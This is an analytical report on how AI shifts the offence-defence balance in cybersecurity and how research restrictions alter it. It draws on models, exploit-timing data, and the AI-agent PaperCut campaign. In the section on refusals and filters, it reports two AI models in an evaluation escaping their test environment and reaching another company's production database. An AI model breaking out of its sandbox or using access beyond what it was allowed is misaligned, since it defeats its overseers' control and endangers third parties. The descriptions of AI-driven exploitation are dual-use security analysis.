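# The balance between AI-enabled attack and defence, and how restrictions on research change it

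## What is the offence-defence balance, and what counts as a research restriction?

The offence-defence balance measures how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Robert Jervis proposed the idea in international relations in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. Computer security researchers later borrowed it, and they now use it to ask how artificial intelligence affects the contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems. AI models can find flaws in widely used software that human reviewers missed for decades, and people can use these findings either to repair the software or to break into systems that run it.

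Governments and AI companies have responded partly with research restrictions, which are rules or decisions that slow AI research, keep its results secret, or limit who may use a model. Whether a restriction protects anyone depends on how it changes the offence-defence balance, a term that writers use to mean several different things.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. For computers, taking territory becomes something like stealing a hospital's patient records, and the definition carries over:

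balance = what the attacker must spend to succeed ÷ what the defender spends to prevent it

Suppose a hospital spends 100 on protecting its records. If a criminal gang needs to spend 50 to get at them, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 0.5, and attack is cheaper than defence. If the gang needs 200, the ratio is 2 and the defender has the advantage. Who wins also depends on the gang's budget. A gang with 300 to spend gets in in either case, while a gang with 40 never does. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, recalls the traditional rule of thumb that an invader in a land war needs a force three times the size of the defender's. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in computer security, though Lohn finds no consensus on that.

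The ratio is hard to estimate. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million. Some of that spread must come from comparing very different operations, but some comes from differences in which costs are counted. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe running it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole search cost under $20,000. The single run that found the worst flaw, a 27-year-old mistake that let outsiders crash a machine, cost under $50. The larger figure covers only the search and includes the cost of several dozen other findings, but it is the better estimate of what a searcher must be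 ready to spend, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, prefers a measure that includes what each side stands to gain: the benefit of attacking minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defending minus its cost. The two measures give different results for Stuxnet, the malicious program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton judges that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, largely because they needed human spies to learn how the plant ran, and that it delayed the Iranian programme by less than three months. On cost alone, the defence had the advantage. Yet both sides valued the nuclear programme at much more than they spent, so the attack could still look worthwhile to those who ordered it. The cost ratio measures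 how hard an attack is and leaves out whether anyone would find it worth the cost, which is mostly an advantage when asking what AI changes. Under either measure, Slayton argues, a balance exists only for a particular kind of operation between particular opponents, and a claim that "cyberspace" as a whole favours the attacker hides important differences.

Another way to measure the balance is to have attackers and defenders compete directly, rather than compare their costs. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended machines in live contests that also scored whether services stayed up. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service running, the difference between the attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. The paper presents this as near-parity, which slightly overstates the result, since failing to detect a difference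 is weaker than showing that none exists. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence, which any measure of the balance has to define.

### Level, trend, harm and delay

The level of the balance is the ratio at one moment, and the trend is the direction in which it is moving. Someone can believe that attackers have the advantage today and also that AI is eroding it. Lohn collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each of them without deciding which side is ahead. That seems the right approach for policy, since governments want to shift the ratio towards defence wherever it stands now. Factors other than new technology can also drive the trend. Under one pattern, called offensive-then-defensive scaling, equal growth in both sides' investment first helps attackers and later helps defenders.

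Harm can rise while the balance stays fixed. Suppose a thousand firms each spend 100 on security, and breaking into any one of them costs an attacker 200. Ten gangs that can each afford one attack a year produce ten break-ins. If ten more gangs start attacking, there are twenty break-ins, but the ratio of attack cost to security spending is still 2. The number of break-ins also doubles if the original ten gangs find twice as many firms worth robbing and each pays for a second attack with the proceeds of the first. A rising number of attacks is therefore poor evidence that the balance has shifted, or that AI played a part. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that observed increases could reflect help from AI or better detection.

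The balance also depends on delay, the time between an attack becoming possible and the remedy being in place. A long delay helps attackers because they can reuse one method against many victims. But defenders can fall behind even when the measured delay holds steady. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) discusses figures from the security firm Qualys on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The number of instances that organisations had to deal with grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days. The median covers only closed instances, so it stayed the same even though security teams closed a smaller share of the total.

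### The life of a software flaw

A mistake in code may do no harm for years. In 2003, programmers introduced one into FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. When the code was reorganised in 2010, the mistake became a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use. Carlini and colleagues report that every human reviewer since then had missed it, as had every automated tool that tests the program with random files, until Mythos Preview found it. They think it would be hard to turn into an exploit, a working method of doing harm with the flaw. Discovery and exploitation are separate steps, and some flaws that are discovered are never exploited.

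If attackers find a software flaw first, they can build an exploit and keep it secret, and defenders may learn of the flaw only from victims. Security professionals call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers are already using it when it becomes publicly known. A defender who finds a flaw first usually tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, all of which had been fixed in the next version. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Once a patch is out, protection depends on patch adoption, meaning that whoever runs the software installs the fix, and this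 is slow. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most cyberattacks use known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched. Technical staff often have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many fixes require taking a system offline.

Software makers leave some known flaws unpatched. Sistany argues that most unfixed flaws used to be ones nobody had found, whereas easier discovery produces flaws that somebody has recorded, rated and postponed. Sistany measures this with remediation coverage, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. A company that confirms 100 flaws and fixes 60 before release ships the other 40. Those 40 are probably worse than a random sample, since companies tend to make the easy repairs first and leave the deep design faults, which are often the ones attackers value. Sistany concedes that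 difficulty of repair is only loosely correlated with value to attackers, since some memory errors are easy to fix and still fetch high prices. Attackers also have reason to steal the list of postponed flaws.

With dates for each stage, one could measure the gaps between them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, define several, including these:

- time to patch, from the report to the maker until the fix;
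- disclosure to exploit, from publication of the flaw until evidence of its use in attacks;
- exploitation to patch, which is positive if the fix came after the first recorded attack and negative if it came before.

An older framework they draw on adds the time of exposure, from the release of a fix until an organisation installs it. The data needed to measure these intervals are incomplete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure of 98% of them, but found a dated patch for only 15.7% and a dated report to the maker for none. Nearly two thirds of the exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which comes after the attacks began. The records also lack dates of creation, and organisations do not share their installation dates. Any single figure for the time between attack and remedy therefore rests on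 a small and rather unrepresentative set of cases.

### Why one skill serves both sides

Attackers and defenders both have to find a system's flaws. Well before the current models, Slayton argued that human defenders need to know how to compromise a system, and that one of the best ways to protect a network is to attack it yourself under controlled conditions. The same holds for AI. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If that is right, a developer cannot easily build a model that excels at repairing software but can't help attack it.

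The overlap is not complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) stresses that an attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit. A defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it. Models can be better at one side's work than the other's. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. But building exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms.

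Circumstances outside the model also affect what each side can do with the skill. Hospitals and power companies need to know that an AI tool is reliable before they use it on their systems, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to assure them of this. Attackers can tolerate a tool that fails most of the time. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) sort such circumstances into a taxonomy of six elements with two dimensions each. They treat AI systems as broadly neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, and society as a whole as the party at risk.

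| Element | Two dimensions | Effect on attack and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability potential | Breadth across fields; depth within a field | Sets how much the system could do for either side |
| Accessibility and control | Who gets access and at what cost; how richly users can interact with the system | Wide access helps defenders and lowers the barrier to misuse |
| Adaptability | How easily users can modify the system; how easily its knowledge transfers to other models | Lets defenders respond quickly and lets attackers repurpose the system |
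| Proliferation, diffusion and release | Control over distribution; reach and ease of integration | Determines how fast each kind of use spreads |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Technical safeguards; monitoring and auditing | Mainly hold back misuse |
| Sociotechnical context | Geopolitical stability; strength of regulation | Shapes all the other elements |

The taxonomy is a checklist that does not weight its elements or produce a number, and Corsi and colleagues leave measurement to future work. They do single out access as a possible bottleneck, because tight control over who may use a system limits its potential for both attack and defence, however capable it is.

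### Five kinds of restriction

A general slowdown holds back AI progress as a whole, for instance by capping the computing power that developers may use for training. It affects the developers of the most advanced models first, and attackers and defenders only later, when they lack the models they would otherwise have used.

A halt in one field is narrower. It first affects that field's specialists at the laboratories that comply, including those who look for weaknesses so that they can be repaired. A widely debated example in December 2026 concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump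 administration then reportedly asked the laboratories to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed accounts of such a request.

Secrecy lets research go ahead but withholds the results. It first affects outside researchers and the users of the affected product, who cannot check a finding or guard against it. Carlini and colleagues withheld details of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found because more than 99% were still unpatched when they wrote about the model. They published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which will let outsiders confirm later that the findings existed, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Research on attacks does not always require secrecy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses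 with Claude* (2026) openly describes two new attacks that affected no system in use, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and one on a reduced version of the common cipher AES.

Limits on early access to a model affect legitimate users outside the chosen group. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), these partners had the model before other firms and researchers could get anything comparable. This is defender-first access, and in this case it came with secrecy about the flaws the model found. A company can also restrict only some of a model's capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first keep the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI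 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Refusals built into a model and the filters a provider runs around it block particular requests, such as those to write malware. They first affect the provider's own customers who do security work, because an honest tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. The provider can switch its filters off. Sistany recounts that OpenAI did so in an internal evaluation to measure two models' full capabilities, and that both models broke out of their test environment and reached a production database at another company, Hugging Face. Attackers can also avoid these restrictions by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues observe that when attackers use such a model offline, no provider can see their requests.

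## Does equal growth in effort favour attackers or defenders?

If AI makes attackers and defenders better at finding software flaws at the same time and by the same amount, the side that benefits may depend on how much both already search. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models software security and finds that equal growth helps attackers while both sides search little, and helps defenders once both search a lot. The paper also points out that some definitions of the offence-defence balance implicitly assume a fixed ratio of costs, which is often false. Under a fixed ratio, an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence would need $6 million to overcome $2 million, so equal growth would favour neither side. In the paper's model, a restriction that slows both sides equally keeps both at a lower level of search, which can leave defenders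 safer or less safe.

### Success as a function of both investments

The model starts from a contest success function, a kind of formula that economists use to study conflict. It turns both sides' investments into the attacker's expected success:

expected success = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests. Both can be amounts of money or capability, such as troops or discovered flaws. Success can be anything the attacker wants more of.

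Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. The first is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a given level of success. It is the inverse of the cost ratio from the previous section, so a larger number means an easier attack. The second is the level of success the attacker can expect at a given ratio of investments, such as one to one. Both measures depend on how much the defender invests, and scaling is how they change as that investment grows. Under offensive-then-defensive scaling, they rise and then fall.

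A wall along a border shows why the amount of effort matters. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. Before the Second World War, France ended its Maginot Line short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

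### Armies on a border

In their invasion model, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly along a line. The attacker masses troops at a few points, up to the density at which they start to get in each other's way. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must outnumber them at any point to break through there. The attacker's success is the size of the force that gets past the line.

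Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with an example in which the defender covers ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at any of them, and the attacker can send at most one unit of force to each. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets a total of 1.2 through. With four units each, it strikes four points but gets only 0.2 through at each, for a total of 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and nothing gets through because the attacker can send only one unit against it.

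The model leaves out reinforcements and differences in terrain, but Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to its assumptions do not remove the basic pattern. They also apply it to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, forcing it to spread its troops along the coast. Germany could have held every plausible landing site more easily if both sides had had far larger forces. If both forces had been far smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland.

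### A program with 100 flaws

In the software model, a program has N flaws, and success is the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left:

expected success = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender missed.

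As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker finds 100 × p flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, so the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender doesn't know about.

| Chance p of finding a flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws only the attacker knows |
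|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |

At p = 0.1 the defender's search hardly matters, because it uncovers only one of the ten flaws the attacker finds. This fits an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, that defensive searching achieves little because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws defenders find. At p = 0.9 the argument fails, because the defender finds 81 of the attacker's 90.

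Defenders fare worse if an attacker needs only one flaw to get in. To find, on average, one flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker must find 1.1 flaws if the defender has found 10 of the 100, two if the defender has found 50, and ten if the defender has found 90. By this measure too, the trend favours the defender after the halfway point, because the number of flaws the attacker must find then starts to rise as a share of the number the defender has found. But the attacker can still succeed by finding fewer flaws than the defender until the defender has found 99.

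### Why both cases have the same shape

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- a defender who fully covers a point is safe there;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where the defender is weak;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

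A border has a limited length and a program has a limited number of flaws, so in both cases the defender eventually runs out of gaps to close.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each missile fired at a ship meets one interceptor, which works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past it hits. With ten of each, two missiles hit on average, and with a hundred of each, twenty do. To reach saturation, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would collide with one another. Equal growth therefore keeps helping the attacker. For software, the answer depends on whether defenders can reach the far end of the table.

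### What an equal restriction does

A restriction that holds back both sides equally moves them up the table. If it cuts both from p = 0.3 to 0.1, the number of flaws only the attacker knows falls from 21 to 9. If it cuts both from 0.9 to 0.7, the number rises from 9 to 21. A cut from 0.7 to 0.3 leaves it at 21, even though both sides find far fewer flaws. Depending on the starting value of p, the same rule could protect the users of one program and expose the users of another.

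*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of the starting point for Windows. It had seven AI models search twelve core components of a December 2025 version of Windows, each with the same budget and no hints. It also identified 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in those components over the next nine months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, had found 37 of these (16%), and all seven together had found 58 (25%). Both figures are well short of the halfway point, in the range where more searching by both sides helps attackers. But the best model's search cost only about $4,300, and a government could spend far more. Microsoft also has the source code, which the models did not have.

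Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes it is approaching the other end. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. If both judgements are right, slowing attackers' and defenders' searches equally would currently help Windows users and harm Firefox users.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Mozilla argues that Firefox's stock of bugs is finite because people designed the browser in modules so that they could reason about it, and because AI has not yet found a bug there that an elite human researcher could not have found. That argument is reasonable, but it is little help in estimating how many bugs are left. According to Willison, Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from about 20 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, so the hidden stock was clearly large.

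It is also hard to tell when a search is nearly complete. In the Windows test, xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 bugs in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. Anyone who had used only Grok might have concluded that there was little left to find, but GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 in the same components. A searcher that stops finding bugs may have reached the limit of its own ability, with many left that a better one could find.

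The assumption that no new flaws appear is weaker. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, observe that systems rarely stay still and that even repairs can introduce flaws. AI-written code weakens the assumption further, because developers can produce more code and may understand less of it. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could make bugs more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. In the 100-flaw program, suppose that better tools raise p from 0.7 to 0.8 for both sides, while new code doubles the number of flaws to 200. The attacker then holds 32 flaws that the defender has not found, up from 21. To get back to 21, both sides would have to reach p = 0.88. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than developers add them.

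Searchers also differ in skill. The seven models in the Windows test found between 4 and 116 bugs on identical budgets. Finding the right file is only part of the difficulty. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers told publicly available models which file to examine for each of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, though differences in search budget and set-up may explain part of the gap.

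If the attacker finds each of 100 flaws with chance a and the defender with chance d, the attacker holds 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws that the defender has missed. This number is 63 if the attacker's chance is 0.9 and the defender's is 0.3, but only 3 if they swap places. If the attacker's chance is always a fixed fraction of the defender's, fewer flaws are exposed than when their chances are equal, but the number still peaks when the defender finds half the flaws.

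The example also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe raise the possibility that two automated tools might find more of the same flaws than two human searchers do, which would help defenders and could even cancel the attackers' early gains. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company AISLE, provide some support in *HoF-Bench*. They gave ten small, cheap models four attempts each at 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, after pointing the models to the right files. Of these flaws, 21 were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the models had succeeded independently at their measured rates, each of those groups would have contained less than one flaw on average. The results overlap because some flaws are easy to find and others are hard. In the extreme case, where half the flaws are obvious to everyone and half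 are invisible to everyone, attackers find no flaws that defenders miss.

The Windows test, by contrast, suggests that different models mostly find different defects. Seventy of the defects that the models found still crashed Windows nine months later, and only 16 of those had been found by more than one model. Often another model had already looked at the faulty function and reported nothing. The 70 exclude everything Microsoft had fixed in the meantime, probably including many of the easier finds, so they understate the overlap. But even runs of the same model differ. In the AISLE test, a model that found a flaw usually found it in only some of its four attempts. A defender who uses the same model as the attacker therefore can't assume that they will both find the same flaws.

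The 2019 model's most important assumption for restrictions is that repair is free and instant, so the defender closes every flaw it finds. Suppose the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds before they can do harm. The attacker's usable flaws then number 25.5 at p = 0.3, 45.5 at p = 0.7 and 49.5 at p = 0.9. The number no longer peaks and then falls, so more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Cutting p from 0.9 to 0.7 for both sides now reduces exposure slightly, whereas with full repair the same cut more than doubled exposure. In this example, the curve turns down only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds.

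AI-driven search strains this assumption because it finds flaws without ensuring that anyone installs the fixes. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Many organisations do not meet this condition. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They suggest that neglect used to be a fairly sensible gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and most firms were not worth their time. Cheaper attacks make it a worse gamble. Delay also changes the effect of equal growth in effort. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that keep arriving and repairs that take time, and finds that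 speeding up both sides equally leaves the long-run number of open flaws unchanged.

Cunningham, in draft notes on the economics of attack and defence, distinguishes flaws that defenders can repair from flaws they can only watch. Better search favours the defender when flaws can be repaired, because they run out, and the attacker when flaws can only be watched, because the defender's attention is limited. If the defender of the 100-flaw program can guard only 20 flaws, the attacker has 24 unguarded ones at p = 0.3 and 72 at p = 0.9.

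### When attackers wear down defences

Much of everyday security consists of watching: software flags suspicious logins, and analysts sort through the alerts. Attackers can learn to evade the software or swamp the analysts. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a contest success function, in which the chance of a break-in is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here a and d are the attacker's and defender's investments in AI, and q₀ is the chance of a break-in when neither has invested. The strength of the attack is h(a), which starts at 1 and grows as the attacker invests. The effectiveness of each unit of defence is δ(a), which shrinks as the attacker invests, and this is the "discount" of the title. The last term, s, is how much useful information the defender's monitoring provides.

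Bono then defines a ratio of marginal effectiveness, R. It is the amount by which a little more attack raises the chance of a break-in, divided by the amount by which a little more defence lowers it. Below 1, extra defence has the larger effect. The ratio is the sum of two terms, in which a prime marks a rate of change:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / (h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

The first term is the attacker's gain from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, is the gain from degrading existing defences. This premium is zero when there are no defences and grows with every unit the defender adds. The first term also grows with d, because defence has diminishing returns in this formula, so R would rise with the defender's investment even if attackers eroded no defences.

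As a simplified case, let δ and s both start at 1, and suppose the attacker has not invested yet. Its first investments would strengthen attacks at a rate of 40% per unit and erode the defence at 20% per unit. R is then 0.4 with no AI defence, 1.0 after the defender invests one unit, and 1.6 after two. For any given amount of attack, more defence still lowers the chance of a break-in, and Bono finds that a strong enough defence can make AI attacks unprofitable where erosion is weak.

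R also depends on how many systems the defender has to watch. If a fixed team of analysts divides its attention among ten systems, the starting ratio rises from 0.4 to 4. If what the team learns from one system applies fully to detecting attacks on the others, the ratio returns to 0.4. Bono argues, without a formal derivation, that separate organisations will share too little of this information, since each captures only a fraction of the benefit. A secrecy rule that kept defenders from comparing attacks would reduce sharing further.

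Bono's result differs from the 2019 one because the attacker can always degrade what the defender has built. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender eventually closes almost every gap, and the attacker cannot reopen any by investing more. Bono studies how much each side would choose to invest, rather than equal growth, but one can extend the simplified case to compare the two models. Suppose the chance of a break-in starts at 50%, and that as the attacker's investment a rises, attack strength grows as √(1 + 0.8a) and the effectiveness of defence falls as 1/(1 + 0.2a), which satisfies Bono's conditions. The chance of a break-in then falls to 39% if each side invests five units, but rises to 54% if each invests fifty.

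In Bono's model, equal growth helps defenders first and attackers later, the reverse of the 2019 order. Cutting both sides from fifty units to five would make the defender safer. The attackers' later advantage depends on attack strength growing without limit. If it levelled off, the defender could keep its early gains. Bono does not estimate either curve from data, so it remains unknown whether equal growth would first help or harm real monitoring systems.

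## What happens when attack and defence both speed up?

The investment models in the previous section mostly leave out time. AI can shorten many of the steps in attack and defence, though not all by the same amount. A model of flaws waiting in a queue shows how one slow step can undo the gains from speeding up the others.

### Measured speeds

Estimates of the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack range from days to months. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average gap of three days (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* covers 495 flaws whose first known exploitation came in the first half of 2026, and reports a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The difference is probably mostly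 due to the samples, because Garrity's company, VulnCheck, counts flaws of any severity and age, including some that had been public for years before anyone attacked them. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) falls in between, with attackers striking 36% of 332 exploited flaws within a day of publication and 63% within a week.

Attackers move fastest when someone has published a working exploit. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports the security company's finding that attackers struck 91% of the exploited flaws with public exploit code within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes. But all these figures leave out the large majority of flaws, for which there is no evidence of any attack. The number of fast attacks has not grown much either. Garrity counts about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in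 line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

Many attacks start before a patch exists. Google's researchers measure the time to exploit from the patch's release. Their average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attacks came before the patch on average. A few extreme cases can skew such an average. In 2025 the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws was 5 days, but the mean was 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. AI is also not the obvious cause of the acceleration. In *M-Trends 2026*, which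 draws on Google's investigations of break-ins, Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

The time software makers take to write a patch is the least documented, because public records rarely show when they learned of a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, and that some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. By late May 2026, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The two-week average presumably covers only those 75, so the average for all 530 is probably longer. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger.

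Installing patches usually takes longer than writing them. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US list, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The Moody's data date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

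Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the delay on the growing number of flaws. The underlying numbers are the Qualys figures mentioned earlier. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the number of cases organisations had to deal with grew 7.7-fold over four years. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after the flaw was added to the US list, up from 27% in 2024.

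Verizon suggests that these data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that relies on people to sort flaws, approve changes and wait for a maintenance window. Such work is calendar-bound defence. Its pace depends on people and institutions, and better AI does little to speed it up. Qualys promotes automated patching as the answer, so it has an interest in describing the limit as firm. Some organisations do better by patching likely targets before they appear on the US list. They closed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all cases closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

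### The PaperCut campaign

An attack in August 2026 shows how these times fit together. PaperCut makes software that schools and businesses use to manage printing. On 27 August it issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to work on the same flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed what happened.

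At 14:44 on 31 August the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch. AI agents compared the two versions to locate the flaws, wrote exploits and tested them. They also built a practice network and a list of possible targets. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, they broke into a real server in Australia. The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

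The four hours run from when the attacker started work. The first break-in came about four days after the patch, and most of that time passed before the attacker began. Anyone who had installed the patch within three days was safe from this campaign. An organisation that took the 43 days in Verizon's study would have been exposed whether the attacker needed four hours or four weeks. Nobody ran the same campaign without AI, so the time AI saved is unknown. The speed also didn't carry over to every stage of the attack. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of the organisations, and an ordinary web firewall blocked the attack in at least one case.

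The US government has moved towards deadlines on this scale. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to prioritise high-risk flaws and defer less urgent ones. The deadline is three days for flaws that meet all four of the order's risk criteria, CyberScoop reports.

### A queue of flaws and a crowd of attackers

The queue model in the previous section counted open flaws and found that speeding up both sides equally leaves their number unchanged. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add the attackers who gather around each flaw. Their model has six rates:

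- γ: new flaws appear in the system;
- δ: defenders discover any given flaw;
- μ: defenders patch the flaws they have discovered, one at a time and in order of discovery;
- λ₀: attackers find a given flaw on their own;
- λ: each active attacker draws in another, for instance by sharing an exploit;
- θ: each active attacker uses the flaw once and then leaves.

The model counts how many times attackers use a flaw before the defender patches it. The paper calls each use an "exploit", but this report calls it an "attack" because "exploit" can also mean the program an attacker uses. In the model, patching ends all attacks on the flaw, so for software with many users, μ has to include installation of the patch.

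The crowd of attackers grows at the net rate κ = λ − θ, plus the newcomers who arrive on their own. If a flaw appeared t months ago, the expected number of active attackers is

n(t) = (λ₀/κ) × (e^(κt) − 1)

Each of them attacks at rate θ, so the expected number of attacks up to that time is

D(t) = (θλ₀/κ) × [(e^(κt) − 1)/κ − t]

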